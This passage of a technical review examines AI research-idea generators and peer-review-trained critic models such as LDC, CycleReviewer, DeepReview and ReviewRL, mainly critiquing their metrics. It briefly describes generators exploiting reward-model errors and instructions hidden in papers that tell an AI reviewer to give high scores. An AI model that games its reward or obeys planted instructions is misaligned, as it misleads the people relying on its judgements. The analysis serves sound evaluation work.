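That is 0.69 if half the ideas pass and 2.3 if a tenth do. A very strict filter could still favour ideas that Judge overrates, but only ones the generator would have written anyway.

### What the team measured

Sanyal and colleagues tested Judge on reviews written after a cutoff date, so that it couldn't have trained on them. They give October 2024 and the start of 2025 as example cutoffs but don't settle on one. They compared predicted scores with real ones and assessed the quality of the written reviews by reading them. They report that both versions of Judge consistently beat the Qwen models they were built from and other leading language models.

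The paper reports no scores to support this and doesn't name the other models. Readers therefore can't tell how large the advantage was, or whether the 72-billion-weight version did better than the small one, although both were trained to find that out. One of the paper's measures was root mean squared error. A program that gives every paper the average score can beat a human reviewer on this measure, but the paper doesn't compare Judge with such a program.

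The account sumuks published the training record of what looks like an early version of Judge, *purple-wintermute-0.1-7b*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The account name matches the co-author Sumuk Shashidhar, and the paper calls both versions "wintermute". The loss on validation text fell from 1.91 at the first check to 1.40. At a loss of 1.40, the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Validation loss barely improved in the last third of training while training loss kept falling, which usually means that a model has begun to memorise its examples.

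These losses are weak evidence about the model's judgement. They cover the input text as well as the output, so they partly measure how well the model predicts the abstract or review it was given. The validation text was 0.5% of the same dataset rather than a set of later reviews, and the training data may well include other reviews of the same papers.

The figure of 600,000 reviews is uncertain too. *openreview_2025_wildcard*, a dataset from Spiral Works, where several of the co-authors work, has 626,000 rows. *ReviewArena*, a 2026 dataset covering seven major venues, has only 196,099 reviews of 51,529 papers. Smaller conferences and workshops may account for some of the difference. But in *openreview raw*, a dataset with the same columns uploaded by another user, some rows labelled "review" are replies in which authors thank their reviewers and defend their papers. Unless the team removed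 such replies, Judge learned from some of them as if they were criticism.

According to the paper, Spark has produced and filtered over 10,000 ideas. This shows that it can run at scale, but the paper doesn't give the share that passed. It prints one idea in full, a proposal for a music-writing program that learns to reduce the "psychological entropy" of its material, but leaves out Judge's reviews and the verdict. No experts checked the filtered ideas. A basic test would be to show experts a mix of accepted and rejected ideas without the verdicts and see whether they preferred the accepted ones, although experts' opinions of an idea may not predict how it turns out.

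No one seems to have published an independent test of Judge since. The 2026 survey *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* lists Spark with the Spark paper's own figures of 600,000 reviews and 10,000 ideas.

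## LDC: three review-trained scores that steer the wording of an idea

*LDC* (Li, Jing and colleagues, 2024) uses three reward models as critics, both to train the generator and to influence what it emphasises as it writes, whereas Spark's critic can only discard finished ideas. Given a published paper, the generator writes a follow-up idea with a method and an experiment plan. One reward model scores novelty, or how far the idea differs from existing work. Another scores feasibility, or how practical it would be to carry out in one or two months with limited computing power. The third scores effectiveness, or how likely the idea is to improve experimental results. The team first posted the work in December 2024, and the current version dates from September 2026.

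### Who supplied the labels

The team collected 6,765 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2023 and 2024, both accepted and rejected, of which 5,687 were usable. They used 1,000 ICLR papers to fine-tune the generator, 3,271 papers to train the reward models and 500 for evaluation. Experts rated ideas generated from 30 of the evaluation papers.

For fine-tuning, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, extracted the main idea from each of the 1,000 papers and picked the cited work that mattered most to it. The generator then learned to write the idea when given the cited work. The reward models learned from these labels:

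| Score | 2023 papers | 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | The reviewers' own novelty scores | Llama 3's estimate from the title, abstract, recent related work and reviews |
| Feasibility | Llama 3's estimate from the method, experimental set-up and reviews | The same |
| Effectiveness | Llama 3's estimate from the results and reviews | The same |

At most a third of the labels came directly from reviewers, and only a sixth if half the papers date from 2023. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the reward models' feedback as aligned with expert evaluations, and an appendix describes the review data as "manually scored". Only the 2023 novelty scores were scored manually. For everything else, reviewers supplied comments and Llama 3 turned them into numbers. A feasibility label can reflect expert judgement if a reviewer complained, for example, that a method needs too much memory, but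 if the reviews never discussed feasibility, the label comes from Llama 3 alone.

Because Llama 3 supplied nearly all the labels, the reward models will also have learned its consistent errors. The novelty labels come from both Llama 3 and human reviewers, so if Llama 3 gives higher scores, the reward model will learn that topics popular in 2024 are more novel than those popular in 2023. The prompt also told Llama 3 to count everything online before July 2024 as existing work. ICLR 2024 papers were already public by then, so Llama 3 could mark one down for resembling later papers that built on it.

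The feasibility model has hardly any examples of infeasible ideas, because conference papers normally report finished experiments. The effectiveness labels depend mostly on results, which a newly generated idea doesn't have, so the effectiveness model mixes the idea with its outcome, as Spark's Judge does.

### Three rewards and three controllers

Each reward model is a language model with a small added network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. PPO trains the generator on these scores. Unlike GRPO, it uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward. The generator writes a whole idea and receives its reward at the last token. If the reward is higher than the estimate, training makes the idea's wording more likely.

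PPO, like GRPO, has a clipping rule, which here takes effect once a token's probability has risen by 20%. But the objective Li and colleagues give has no KL penalty, so the generator has more room to exploit mistakes in the reward models.

During the same training, the generator acquires three controllers, one for each score. A controller changes the hidden state, the list of numbers that the model computes from the text so far and uses to choose the next token. If *M* is the original hidden state, the changed one is

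$$M' = M + \epsilon_n W_n M + \epsilon_f W_f M + \epsilon_e W_e M.$$

The matrices *W* are learned, and the strengths ε set how much novelty (*n*), feasibility (*f*) and effectiveness (*e*) influence the text. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, 2 and 1, and the novelty controller's change *WₙM* was 0.1 and −0.3. With the other controllers off, a novelty strength of 1 would change the hidden state to 2.1 and 0.7, and a strength of 4 would change it to 2.4 and −0.2. With all three strengths at zero, the generator writes as it would without controllers.

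The team trained each controller separately on its own reward, at a strength of 1. They argue that a single combined reward would let the goals cancel out. For example, if improving novelty requires lowering a weight and improving feasibility requires raising it by the same amount, the weight stays where it is and neither score improves. Separate training avoids this and lets a user change the balance between the scores without retraining. But the conflict can return when the program adds the controllers' changes to the same hidden state, because equal and opposite changes cancel there too. LDC also later uses the controllers together and at strengths above 1, although the team didn't train them under either condition.

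### Setting the strengths for each sentence

Li and colleagues' simplest way to use the controllers, static decoding, keeps all three strengths at 1. Dynamic decoding changes them before every sentence, so that an idea can emphasise novelty in the method and feasibility in the experiment plan. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, chooses the strengths.

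To train this network, the team took 1,000 generated ideas with overall scores above 8 out of 10 and ran every sentence through the three reward models. They converted each reward *r* into a strength between 0 and 5:

$$\epsilon = 5 \times \frac{r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the rewards range from 0.2 to 0.9. In a made-up idea about skipping easy pictures, the sentence that introduces the skipping rule gets a novelty reward of 0.76, so its novelty strength is 5 × (0.76 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or 4.0. A later sentence that proposes a test on a public dataset gets rewards of 0.34 for novelty and 0.83 for feasibility, which give strengths of 1.0 and 4.5. The recurrent network learns to predict each sentence's strengths from the preceding sentences. When the generator writes a new idea, these predictions replace the reward models.

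This conversion assumes that the novelty controller should be strong wherever a sentence has a high novelty reward. But the reward rates a sentence that the generator has already written, and doesn't measure whether a different strength would have produced a better one. The reward models also learned from descriptions of whole ideas, so their scores for single sentences may be unreliable. The 1,000 training ideas are also unusual because they scored above 8, while LDC's best system averages 6.3 overall. They probably include many that the scorer overrated.

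In practice, the emphasis shifts from novelty to feasibility around the sixth of ten positions in an idea, roughly where the method ends and the experiment plan begins. A fixed schedule could make the same switch without a network, but the main results don't include that comparison.

### Ratings from GPT-4 and from experts

GPT-4, the main judge, scored ideas from 1 to 10 after a program retrieved related work from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for papers. Fifteen experts also rated ideas, with three experts per idea and about three minutes per rating. Each cell in this table gives GPT-4's average score followed by the experts' average. ResearchAgent is a rival system in which prompted language models review and revise an idea.

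| System | Novelty | Feasibility | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchAgent | 5.2 / 4.9 | 6.0 / 5.8 | 5.3 / 5.1 | 5.3 / 5.2 |
| Llama 2, fine-tuning only | 4.5 / 4.2 | 5.6 / 5.6 | 5.2 / 4.6 | 5.1 / 4.4 |
| Llama 2, with reinforcement learning | 5.3 / 4.9 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 5.5 / 5.1 | 5.4 / 5.3 |
| Llama 2, with dynamic control | 5.7 / 5.3 | 6.1 / 6.2 | 5.8 / 5.2 | 5.8 / 5.6 |
| Llama 3, with reinforcement learning | 5.4 / 5.2 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.6 / 5.5 | 5.7 / 5.4 |
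| Llama 3, with dynamic control | 6.2 / 5.7 | 6.4 / 6.4 | 6.1 / 5.4 | 6.3 / 5.8 |

The best evidence for the reward models is the improvement in ratings when Llama 2 went from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. The experts' overall rating rose by 0.9 points, three times as much as GPT-4's. Dynamic control added less. For Llama 3, the experts' ratings rose by 0.5 points for novelty and 0.7 for feasibility, but their average for effectiveness fell from 5.5 to 5.4, while GPT-4's rose by half a point.

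When the team switched on one controller at a time in Llama 3, each raised GPT-4's rating of the quality it targeted. Novelty rose from 5.4 to 6.3, feasibility from 5.7 to 6.8, and effectiveness from 5.6 to 6.3. Only the novelty controller raised the overall score, by 0.1, and the feasibility controller lowered it from 5.7 to 5.3. With all three controllers on at a fixed strength of 1, the overall score was 6.1.

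Changing the strengths from sentence to sentence therefore added only 0.2 for Llama 3. It added 0.3 for Llama 2 and for a small Qwen model, though Qwen's feasibility fell slightly. The published expert ratings don't include the static versions, so the only evidence for the recurrent network comes from GPT-4.

### Novelty against feasibility

Li and colleagues expected a trade-off from earlier research, in which highly original ideas tended to be harder to carry out. To test it, they raised the strength of the novelty controller and had the ideas scored again:

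| Novelty strength | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

Novelty rose by 0.9 points and feasibility fell by 1.2. The set-up must have differed from the main experiment, where the novelty controller alone gave a feasibility of only 5.3. Experts likewise described the ideas with extra novelty as more creative but sometimes less practical.

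Adding all three controllers to Llama 3 raised both scores, according to GPT-4 and the experts, so the trade-off doesn't always occur. It seems to appear mainly when one controller becomes much stronger than the others.

### A correlation of 0.98

Li and colleagues justify using GPT-4 by its correlation with the experts, which was 0.98 for novelty, 0.95 for feasibility, 0.72 for effectiveness and 0.87 overall. The novelty and effectiveness figures can be reproduced exactly from the average scores of seven systems, the six in the table above and a Qwen model. The correlations show that GPT-4 and the experts rank whole systems similarly, but not that the two agree about individual ideas.

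Individual ideas are much harder to judge. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared scores for 50 research proposals one by one. The two experts' scores correlated at 0.56, and those of the three best model judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. In the LDC study, experts agreed least about novelty, with a kappa of 0.41 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.70 for feasibility. The near-perfect correlation for novelty therefore comes from averaging.

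Two recent studies cast further doubt on model judges of novelty. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) asked experts and models which of two research questions was less obvious. Experts agreed with each other 60% of the time, but experts and models agreed as little as 22% of the time. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) tested model judges, reward models and several text-based measures of novelty against 25,139 expert ratings of research ideas. None of these methods performed well.

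GPT-4 is also not a very independent judge of LDC, because its prompt used the same definitions and scoring scales as Llama 3's labels. A generator that learned to score highly with one language model could well score highly with another that applies the same definitions, without producing better ideas. GPT-4's possible favouritism towards its own writing is a smaller worry. The GPT-4 judge gave 5.6 overall to ideas that an early version of GPT-4 generated from the same inputs, against 6.0 for Llama 2 with dynamic control.

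The expert ratings avoid these problems but come from a small sample. If the ratings of a system's ideas have a standard deviation of about one point, an average over 30 ideas has a standard error of 0.18, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.26. The 0.4-point overall gain from dynamic control in Llama 3 would be about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Comparing ideas generated from the same papers would make the test somewhat more sensitive. The 0.9-point gain from reinforcement learning is much less likely to be chance.

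### LDC in another team's test

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) compared LDC with their own system on 30 open research questions from PhD candidates. Experts scored the anonymised ideas from 1 to 5. LDC averaged 2.62 for novelty, 2.86 for feasibility and 2.67 for effectiveness. A Qwen model with no special training scored higher on all three, at 2.83, 3.29 and 2.93.

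A model judge had rated LDC much more favorably on a different set of questions, taken from NeurIPS 2025 papers. LDC scored 4.28 for novelty and 4.56 for effectiveness on that set, the highest of any system, while the untrained Qwen model scored 3.42 and 3.39. LDC could have learned to produce ideas that model judges score highly, but the change of questions could also explain the difference. On a set of ICLR questions, LDC scored only slightly higher than the untrained model for novelty, and on a third set it scored lower.

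The comparison may also have been unfair to LDC, which was trained to build on a paper rather than answer a bare question. Salimi and colleagues omit LDC from their list of baseline setups, and they were testing it as a competitor to their own system. Still, LDC's advantage may not carry over to other kinds of input.

LDC's first author, Ruochen Li, has since argued against rewarding whole ideas in this way. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) point out that a reward model inherits the biases of its training signal, and that evaluation becomes circular when one group trains both the judge and the system being judged. They prefer to train a generator to predict the next step of a research project, because a person can check that prediction in minutes.

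A blind study started from 26 early ideas and paired the version of each that researchers later carried out with a language model's untested rewrite. A model judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite overall in 10 pairs. It rated the rewrite more feasible in 16 pairs and the researchers' version more feasible in 8, even though the researchers had carried theirs out. With so few pairs, the feasibility result could be chance, but a reward model that learns feasibility from text could make the same mistake.

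## CycleReviewer and later critics that read the whole paper

A critic that reads the whole paper has access to the experiments and writing that reviewers scored. In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained such a critic, CycleReviewer, to reward a model that writes papers. They report that it predicts review scores more accurately than an individual expert does.

### A simulated panel of reviewers

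The team's dataset, Review-5k, contains 4,991 papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and over 16,000 reviews. The team used 4,189 of these papers to fine-tune Mistral-Large-2, an open-weight language model with 123 billion weights, and kept 782 for testing. CycleReviewer receives the text of a paper without its figures. It writes several reviews, in order from the harshest reviewer to the kindest, each listing strengths, weaknesses and scores. A simulated senior reviewer then recommends acceptance or rejection, and the paper's score is the average of the reviewers' overall scores.

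Weng and colleagues chose this order to make the reviews more varied. But the model's input includes the earlier reviews when it writes the later ones, so its reviews are less independent than those of human reviewers who haven't yet read each other's comments.

Nobody knows a paper's true quality, so the team used human reviewers' scores as a reference. For each test paper, they picked one reviewer at random, averaged the other reviewers' scores, and measured how far the chosen reviewer's score and each model's score were from that average. In this table, the absolute error is the average distance in points, and the squared error gives more weight to large misses.

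| Judge | Squared error | Absolute error | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 2.34 | 1.16 | 75.40% |
| CycleReviewer | 1.43 | 0.92 | 74.24% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 3.02 | 1.34 | 50.98% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 6.61 | 2.24 | 52.58% |

By these figures CycleReviewer's absolute error is 21% lower than the human reviewer's, although the paper's abstract puts the reduction at 26.89%.

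CycleReviewer's decision accuracy is good evidence that it can tell papers apart. GPT-4o's results match those of a program that gives every paper the same verdict, which suggests that about half the test papers were accepted and that chance accuracy is roughly 50%. The human reviewer had an advantage on this measure because the area chair had based the decision partly on that reviewer's score.

### When a constant guess beats a reviewer

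The lower error is much weaker evidence. In the earlier model of quality plus independent error, compare one reviewer with the average of *k* others. All of them scored the same paper, so its quality cancels out and only their errors remain. The expected squared error is

$$\sigma_e^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

A program that gives every paper the conference's average score instead misses all the variation in quality:

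$$\sigma_q^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

The second term is the same in both, so the program has the lower error whenever σ²_q is smaller than σ²ₑ. This happens when the reliability of a single score is below 0.5, however many other reviewers there are. Reliability at ICLR 2025 was 0.327. For ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 between two reviewers of the same paper before the rebuttal, which would give the program an even larger advantage.

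The same formulas give a rough estimate of the program's error on CycleReviewer's test. If the human reviewer's squared error of 2.34 came from comparisons with three other reviewers, σ²ₑ is 2.34 ÷ 4/3, or 1.76. With a reliability of 0.327, σ²_q is then 0.85, and the constant guess has an expected squared error of 0.85 + 1.76 ÷ 3, or 1.44. With two other reviewers, it would be 1.54. CycleReviewer's squared error was 1.43. The reliability figure comes from the following year's conference, but the estimate suggests that a program that reads no papers could have achieved most or all of CycleReviewer's advantage over the human reviewer.

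Weng and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that noise in the reference affects every judge equally, so the judge with the lower error estimates quality better. That is correct if reviewers' errors are independent and unbiased, and it also applies to the constant guess.

To rule out the possibility that CycleReviewer was just giving safe, middling scores, its developers showed that its scores were distributed much like the human ones, with some averages above 7 and some below 4. This alone doesn't show that the scores are informative, since randomly shuffling the human scores among the papers would leave the distribution unchanged but remove all information about individual papers.

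Together, though, the distribution and the error are more informative. If a critic's scores are right on average, its squared error is

$$\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_p^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_t\sigma_p,$$

where σ_t is the spread of the reference scores, σ_p is the spread of the critic's predictions and ρ is the correlation between them. The constant guess has an error of σ²_t. A critic with the same error must have a correlation of σ_p / 2σ_t, which is 0.5 if its scores are as spread out as the reference scores and 0.25 if they are half as spread out. CycleReviewer's correlation could therefore have been close to 0.5, which would be a good result, but the paper doesn't report it.

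### Measures that test ranking

Suppose four papers have mean review scores of 4, 5, 6 and 7. A program that gives each of them 5.5 has a mean absolute error of 1 but can't be used to pick the best paper. A critic that gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9 has an error of 2 but ranks them perfectly, and a developer could remove the error by subtracting 2 from each score. The critic is far more useful than the program for filtering or best-of-n selection.

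Rank correlation compares the critic's ordering of the papers with the reviewers' ordering. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the critic gives the higher score to the paper that reviewers scored higher; random guessing would give 50%. The equivalent measure for accept/reject decisions is how often the critic scores an accepted paper above a rejected one.

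In practice, models can predict review scores with low error and still rank papers poorly. In *Paper Circle* (2026), four language models predicted the scores of 50 ICLR 2024 papers with moderate errors, but most of the correlations with human scores were below 0.25. *Style over Substance?* (2026) made the same kind of comparison as CycleReviewer on 504 ICLR 2026 papers and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to the other reviewers' average than a human reviewer did. The study also tested Claude against acceptance decisions, which that comparison leaves out. Claude scored an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time, and its predictions of acceptance did better than giving every paper the same probability.

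### OpenReviewer: more reviews and a smaller model

Idahl and Ahmadi (2024), in *OpenReviewer*, trained a much smaller critic on many more reviews. They collected 141,000 reviews of 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS since 2022 and kept the 79,000 whose reviewers were confident in their judgement. They used the earliest available version of each paper, because later versions often fix the problems the reviews describe. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on this data to write one review at a time.

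OpenReviewer's recommendation matched at least one human reviewer's for 55.5% of 400 papers from NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025, compared with 23.8% for GPT-4o. OpenReviewer's average error was 0.96 points, compared with 2.34 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's average recommendation was 7.7 and the human average was 5.4, so nearly all of its error may have come from scoring papers too high. The comparison doesn't show which model ranks papers better.

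A constant guess would do well here too. Human recommendations had a standard deviation of 1.2. If that describes the papers' average scores, and they are roughly normally distributed, always answering 5.4 would give an average error of about 0.8 × 1.2, or 0.96, the same as OpenReviewer's. If it describes individual scores, the averages vary less, and the constant guess would have a lower average error than OpenReviewer.

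To judge the written reviews, Idahl and Ahmadi had GPT-4o pick which of two reviews was closer to the human ones. It picked OpenReviewer's over its own 60% of the time, and over a larger Llama model's 76% of the time. They acknowledge that this measures resemblance to human reviews, and those can themselves be poor.

### DeepReview: reasoning in stages

*DeepReview* (Zhu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tried to teach a critic the reasoning that published reviews leave out. Its training set has 13,378 examples based on ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers, and each example builds up to the final review in three stages. In the first, a program retrieves about 60 related papers, keeps the ten most relevant and writes a report on novelty. The second combines the human reviews with the authors' replies and turns complaints into suggestions. The third checks each comment against evidence in the paper and gives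 it a confidence level.

Other language models, mainly Qwen and Gemini, wrote these stages. DeepReviewer, a model with 14 billion weights, then learned to reproduce them along with the final review and score. Some of this reasoning benefits from hindsight, because the authors' replies can contain experiments that weren't in the submission. A critic trained on suggestions based on those experiments may learn to sound more certain than the submission justifies.

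The team tested DeepReviewer on 1,286 papers, alongside two smaller versions of CycleReviewer:

| Critic | Squared error, 2024 | Rank correlation, 2024 | Squared error, 2025 | Rank correlation, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer, 8 billion weights | 2.89 | 0.28 | 2.45 | 0.28 |
| CycleReviewer, 70 billion weights | 2.49 | 0.34 | 2.43 | 0.27 |
| DeepReviewer, 14 billion weights | 1.31 | 0.36 | 1.34 | 0.40 |

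On the 2024 papers, DeepReviewer's squared error was almost half that of the larger CycleReviewer, but it ranked the papers only slightly better. The improvement was more meaningful on the 2025 papers, though even there DeepReviewer picked the higher-scoring of two papers only 64% of the time, against 59% for the larger CycleReviewer. It predicted the correct decision for about 68.8% of the 2025 papers, which is no better than the 68.9% it would have got by always answering "reject". On the 2024 papers, where decisions were more evenly divided, it got 64.1% right, compared with 56.3% for always rejecting.

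More reasoning helped DeepReviewer a little. It can skip the three stages and write about 3,000 tokens, or complete them and write about 14,500. Completing the stages raised the rank correlation from 0.326 to 0.355.

A Gemini model preferred DeepReviewer's reviews to those of the larger CycleReviewer for about 97–98% of papers. But the same model had written part of DeepReviewer's training data, so it may have favoured reviews that resembled its own. *PRISM* (2026) gives another reason to doubt the quality of DeepReviewer's reviews. It found that human reviewers criticised rejected papers more severely than accepted ones, while five automated systems, including DeepReview, criticised both in almost the same way.

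Zhu and colleagues also hid instructions in papers telling the critic to give a high score. These raised DeepReviewer's average rating by only 0.31 points, compared with 4.26 for a prompted Gemini model. This resistance is useful against authors who plant such instructions, but it may not help against a generator that learns by trial and error what the critic scores highly, because that generator doesn't need to include instructions.

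### ReviewRL: a reward for accurate scores

A review's score makes up only a few of the thousands of tokens that a critic learns to reproduce during fine-tuning. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, used reinforcement learning to reward the score directly. They first fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on the ICLR 2024 part of DeepReview's data. They then trained it further on nearly 18,000 papers, mostly from ICLR and NeurIPS, with related work retrieved from arXiv. The reward for the score is

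$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{(s - \hat{s})^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

where *s* is the average human score, *ŝ* is the critic's score and *w* sets how quickly the reward falls. With *w* at 1, a perfect prediction earns 1, a miss of one point earns 0.61 and a miss of two earns 0.14.

This reward has the same weakness as CycleReviewer's error measure. Suppose eight papers in ten have an average score of 5.5, one has a 3 and one has an 8. A critic that always predicts 5.5 gets an average reward of 0.81 without reading any of them. If the three kinds of paper are equally common, the same critic gets only 0.36. Since a large share of real scores fall between 5 and 6, Zeng and colleagues removed some papers in that range and repeated those with very high or very low scores. This lowers the average reward for always predicting a middling score and gives the critic more practice at recognising clear successes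 and failures.

In their experiments, when they skipped fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning, the model gave most papers a score of around 6. Rebalancing the data helped but didn't solve the problem until they combined it with fine-tuning. Something similar seems to have happened in *PaperScorer* (2026), which trained critics to predict acceptance. One version trained with reinforcement learning predicted acceptance for about 93% of an ICLR test set in which half the papers had been rejected.

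The score makes up only part of ReviewRL's reward. A second Qwen model compares each review with a reference based on human reviews and gives the review 1 if it is better than the reference and 0 if it isn't. This rating counts as much as the part of the reward that covers the score and the required sections. When the team removed the rating, the reviews became generic and were no better than after fine-tuning alone.

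On 472 ICLR 2025 papers, reinforcement learning raised ReviewRL's rank correlation from 0.34 to 0.63. The 7-billion-weight DeepReviewer reached 0.54 and the 8-billion-weight CycleReviewer 0.48. These figures are far higher than those in DeepReview's own test, but ReviewRL's team chose papers with scores spread evenly across the scale, which are easier to rank than an ordinary batch. DeepReviewer was better at putting pairs of papers in the right order, succeeding 64% of the time compared with 58% for ReviewRL, possibly because this measure counts ties as mistakes.

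A Llama model graded the written reviews and rated ReviewRL highest on all seven criteria, including depth of analysis and factual accuracy. The judge used in training assessed similar qualities, so part of the gain may come from learning to write reviews that language models rate highly.

Combining several rewards can also make a critic less critical. *REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a sum of rewards for different qualities of a review, such as criticism, praise, suggestions and use of information about novelty. During training, criticism tended to fall as most of the other rewards rose. A developer who wants to filter out weak ideas would have to watch for this, because the total reward can rise while the critic becomes more lenient.

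### ProReviewer: collecting evidence before judging

The critics described so far follow a fixed procedure, whatever they find in the paper. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) instead trains an agent that decides what to read next. At each step, the agent opens a section, searches for a passage or ends the review. It keeps a log of the paper's claims, its own open questions and its observations. For example, if the introduction claims that a method is robust across domains, the agent can record the claim, look through the experiments, find only one domain and mark the claim as weak. Every strength and weakness in the final review must cite entries in this log.

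Fang and colleagues collected 5,011 ICLR papers and matched each with the version its reviewers had read and the scores they first gave. They used 4,011 papers from 2025 for training and validation, and 1,000 from 2026 for testing. A Qwen model with 397 billion weights turned human reviews of 1,485 papers into plausible step-by-step investigations, and an 8-billion-weight model was trained to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the smaller model for valid actions, a complete review, a score near the human average, and high ratings from a judge model for the review's technical depth and grounding in the paper.

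ProReviewer is one of the few critics in this line of work that people have evaluated. Five experienced reviewers compared its reviews of 50 papers with those of other systems, without knowing which system wrote each review. They preferred ProReviewer to every rival for actionable advice, grounding and technical depth, with between 51% and 95% of the votes. A much larger prompted system did slightly better at justifying its criticisms.

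The team also tested whether critics could find known mistakes. They took 115 papers, each in three altered versions with one logical error, such as a conclusion that no longer followed from the results. To make the comparison fair, they retrained the other critics on the same data and the same 8-billion-weight Qwen model. Score alignment in this table is 1 minus the average error as a fraction of the scoring scale:

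| Critic, retrained | Score alignment | Inserted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 0.88 | 27% |

The four critics predict scores about equally well, but ProReviewer finds more than ten times as many errors as CycleReviewer, so agreement with reviewers' scores is a poor guide to whether a critic has checked the argument. The alignment figures are also unimpressive, because guessing the same score for every paper would get 0.89 if the guess were off by one point on average.

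A GPT model decided whether each review had identified the error. In a sample of 50 of its decisions, 88% of the detections it reported were correct, so the true detection rates may be slightly lower. Even ProReviewer missed nearly three-quarters of the errors. In some cases it had recorded the error in the log but left it out of the review.

Readers can see such failures in the log. Two people checked 120 points from ProReviewer's reviews and found that the cited log entries supported 98.3% of them, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. In the rest, the agent had often misread a table or added an explanation that wasn't in the paper. ProReviewer doesn't judge novelty or recommend a decision, so it couldn't replace Spark's filter without further work.

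### A simple predictor and the models of 2026

None of this shows how much a critic gains by reading the whole paper. For comparison, Hoepner and colleagues trained a small model on titles and abstracts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with human scores. It uses SPECTER2, an existing model for scientific text, to convert the title and abstract into a list of numbers, and a network with one hidden layer predicts the score from that list. On the same ICLR 2024 papers, an AI reviewer from the company Sakana AI, which prompts a general-purpose language model to review the full paper, reached only 0.16. Another prompted model picked the higher-scoring of two papers 54.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for a small network trained for that task.

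DeepReviewer's rank correlation of 0.36 on ICLR 2024 papers is only slightly higher than the simple predictor's 0.33. The two tests used different papers and slightly different measures, so the comparison is rough, but much of what these critics could predict seems to have been visible in the abstract. The simple predictor didn't check any arguments, and phrases that announced impressive results, such as a speedup over the best existing systems, raised its predictions. When the team trained the predictor on all the conferences and workshops on OpenReview together, it did no better than chance.

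Prompted models have since improved a great deal. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked twenty of them to judge ICLR 2027 submissions and compared their rankings with the average of two human reviewers. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.53, with a median of 0.35. A third human reviewer reached 0.25, which sixteen of the models exceeded. By the reliability formula, this human correlation implies that even a perfect judge of quality could expect only about 0.57, so the best model was close to the limit.

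How well a model's scores match human judgments depends heavily on which model one uses and how. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one GPT model's scores correlated at 0.62 with the average human score on 50 ICLR papers, while another model's showed no correlation. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, GPT-6 Astra's ratings of ICLR 2026 papers separated accepted from rejected ones no better than chance, but its estimates of each paper's percentile were higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one 72% of the time. Percentiles may have worked better because they allow finer distinctions than ratings.

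The 2025 finding therefore no longer holds for prompted models in general. Training still has advantages, since the best versions of *PaperScorer* predicted acceptance more accurately than prompted frontier models and DeepReview did. Part of the prompted models' lead over human reviewers comes from a weaker human baseline, since a single reviewer reached 0.41 in the ICLR 2024 test and only 0.25 here. If ICLR 2027 reviewers used language models as often as ICLR 2026 reviewers did, some of the apparent agreement with humans is agreement between models.

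## CycleResearcher: training and selecting papers by the critic's score

Weng and colleagues built CycleReviewer to train CycleResearcher, a model that writes whole machine-learning papers. They also used CycleReviewer to pick the best of 100 generated papers, and asked human experts to rate papers picked this way. Their results allow a rare comparison between a critic's scores and human ratings for papers optimised for that critic.

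### The training loop

The team first fine-tuned the generator on 12,696 papers that major conferences had accepted between 2022 and 2024. Given a list of references with their abstracts, the generator outlines a motivation and main idea, writes everything up to the method section, then outlines and writes the experiments, results and conclusion. The team trained versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion weights.

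The next stage used the critic, CycleReviewer. Weng and colleagues took 4,152 recent papers from arXiv and kept only their reference lists, which served as topics. The generator wrote three papers for each topic, and CycleReviewer scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring papers formed a preference pair, and training made the generator more likely to write the first and less likely to write the second. Each round used a third of the topics. The updated generator wrote the papers for the next round, and the same critic scored them without further training.

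Suppose three papers on one topic score 4.9, 5.3 and 5.8. The training pairs the 5.8 with the 4.9. If the scores were 5.30, 5.32 and 5.35, it would pair the 5.35 with the 5.30, and that pair would count just as much because the training uses only the order. When scores are that close, their order may be mostly noise.

### SimPO and the likelihood term

The team trained on these pairs with SimPO, short for simple preference optimisation. It needs no reference copy of the generator, which saves memory but also means there is no KL penalty. SimPO assigns each paper *y* a value based on the average log-probability of its tokens, given the references *x*:

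$$r(x, y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x).$$

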